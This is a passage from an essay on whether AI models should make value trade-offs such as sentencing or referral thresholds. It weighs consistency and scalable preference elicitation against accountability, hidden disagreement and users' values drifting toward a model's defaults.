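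Being close to the judges' average is weak evidence that a model is accurate. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 8 years differs by only 2, so it scores better than the judges even though it is harsher than most of them. The average could also be unjust, since it includes whatever mistakes and prejudices the judges share.

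Consistency doesn't remove prejudice either. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty, but they showed the same psychological biases.

### Accuracy about values and authority over them

These studies test whether a model's trade-offs match those of doctors, judges or the public. Even a perfect match would not show that the model should decide. Suppose a system could predict exactly which risk threshold for jail each voter in a county would choose. It would be no more entitled to set the threshold than an accurate pollster is to declare the winner of an election. If the county voted for a threshold of 20% and told the system to apply it, the system would be acting on the voters' authority.

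A patient can give the same kind of permission by telling her doctor to rely on a system that has learned how much she dreads surgery. Without her permission, even a correct prediction does not count as her choice, and someone can ask her while she is awake. Prediction is more useful when she is unconscious, but the law or the people responsible for her care still have to decide how far to rely on it.

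Accuracy also depends on whose values the system is supposed to match. A model whose priorities fall within the range of those held by 25 American doctors may not reflect what a particular patient wants. A system that always gave the majority's answer to the kidney questions would still contradict 17% of the individual answers.

American judges have begun to treat this as a question of authority. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes a federal appeals court's remarks about a trial judge who had described using AI in his work. The court repeated a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". That objection would apply even to a model that always reached the same decision as the judge.

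### The case for delegating trade-offs

The best argument for delegation is that a single system would apply the same threshold to everyone, while judges' thresholds vary widely.

A system could also ask far more people about their values. In the standard gamble method, a patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a gamble that restores normal health with probability p and otherwise kills her. If she finds the two options equally good when p is 90%, the condition is worth 0.9 to her, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. Yu and colleagues explain that asking every patient such questions takes too long, so researchers usually rely on survey averages that may not fit the patient. A language model could put the questions to every patient in plain language and explain them as often as necessary. But people's answers depend on the framing of the choice,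 so a badly designed interview could produce a precise number that doesn't reflect what the patient cares about.

Researchers can also examine a model more thoroughly than a judge. Before the model advises anyone, they can give it a thousand cases, change one fact in each, and see which decisions change. Few judges would agree to such a test. But researchers have to look at the model's decisions, because models' descriptions of their own trade-offs are inaccurate, and they have to repeat the test for each new version and reasoning setting.

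### The case against

Voters can remove an official who sets a bad threshold, and a patient can ask her doctor to justify a recommendation. A model can't be held accountable, though the company that built it could answer for its advice. But if the cost ratio emerged from training, nobody at the company chose it, and there may be nobody prepared to defend it.

Delegation can also hide a disagreement that people should discuss. If half the doctors in a hospital would treat a patient and half would not, using a model that always recommends treatment settles the question without debate. Dickerson and colleagues warn that repeating one answer can make it seem authoritative and harder to contest. This objection is much weaker if a public body or the patient has chosen the ratio and someone has tested that the system follows it. It is strongest against a default that nobody has examined, which is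 what a person gets when they ask a chatbot for advice without stating priorities.

People's values might also shift to match the system's. None of these studies followed users long enough to find out, but such a shift would make it harder to tell whether a system is accurate. Suppose a hospital's doctors consider a missed emergency four times as bad as a needless visit, so they refer patients whose risk is above 20%. They then start using a model that assumes a ratio of ten to one and recommends referral above 9%. After a few years of following its advice, they refer patients at 9% out of habit. The developer infers the doctors' values from their recent decisions, gets a ratio of ten to one, and reports that the model matches their values. The hospital would need a record of the doctors' thresholds from before the model arrived, or a group of doctors who had never used it, to find out whether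 the doctors had changed their minds for good reasons or had just got used to the advice.
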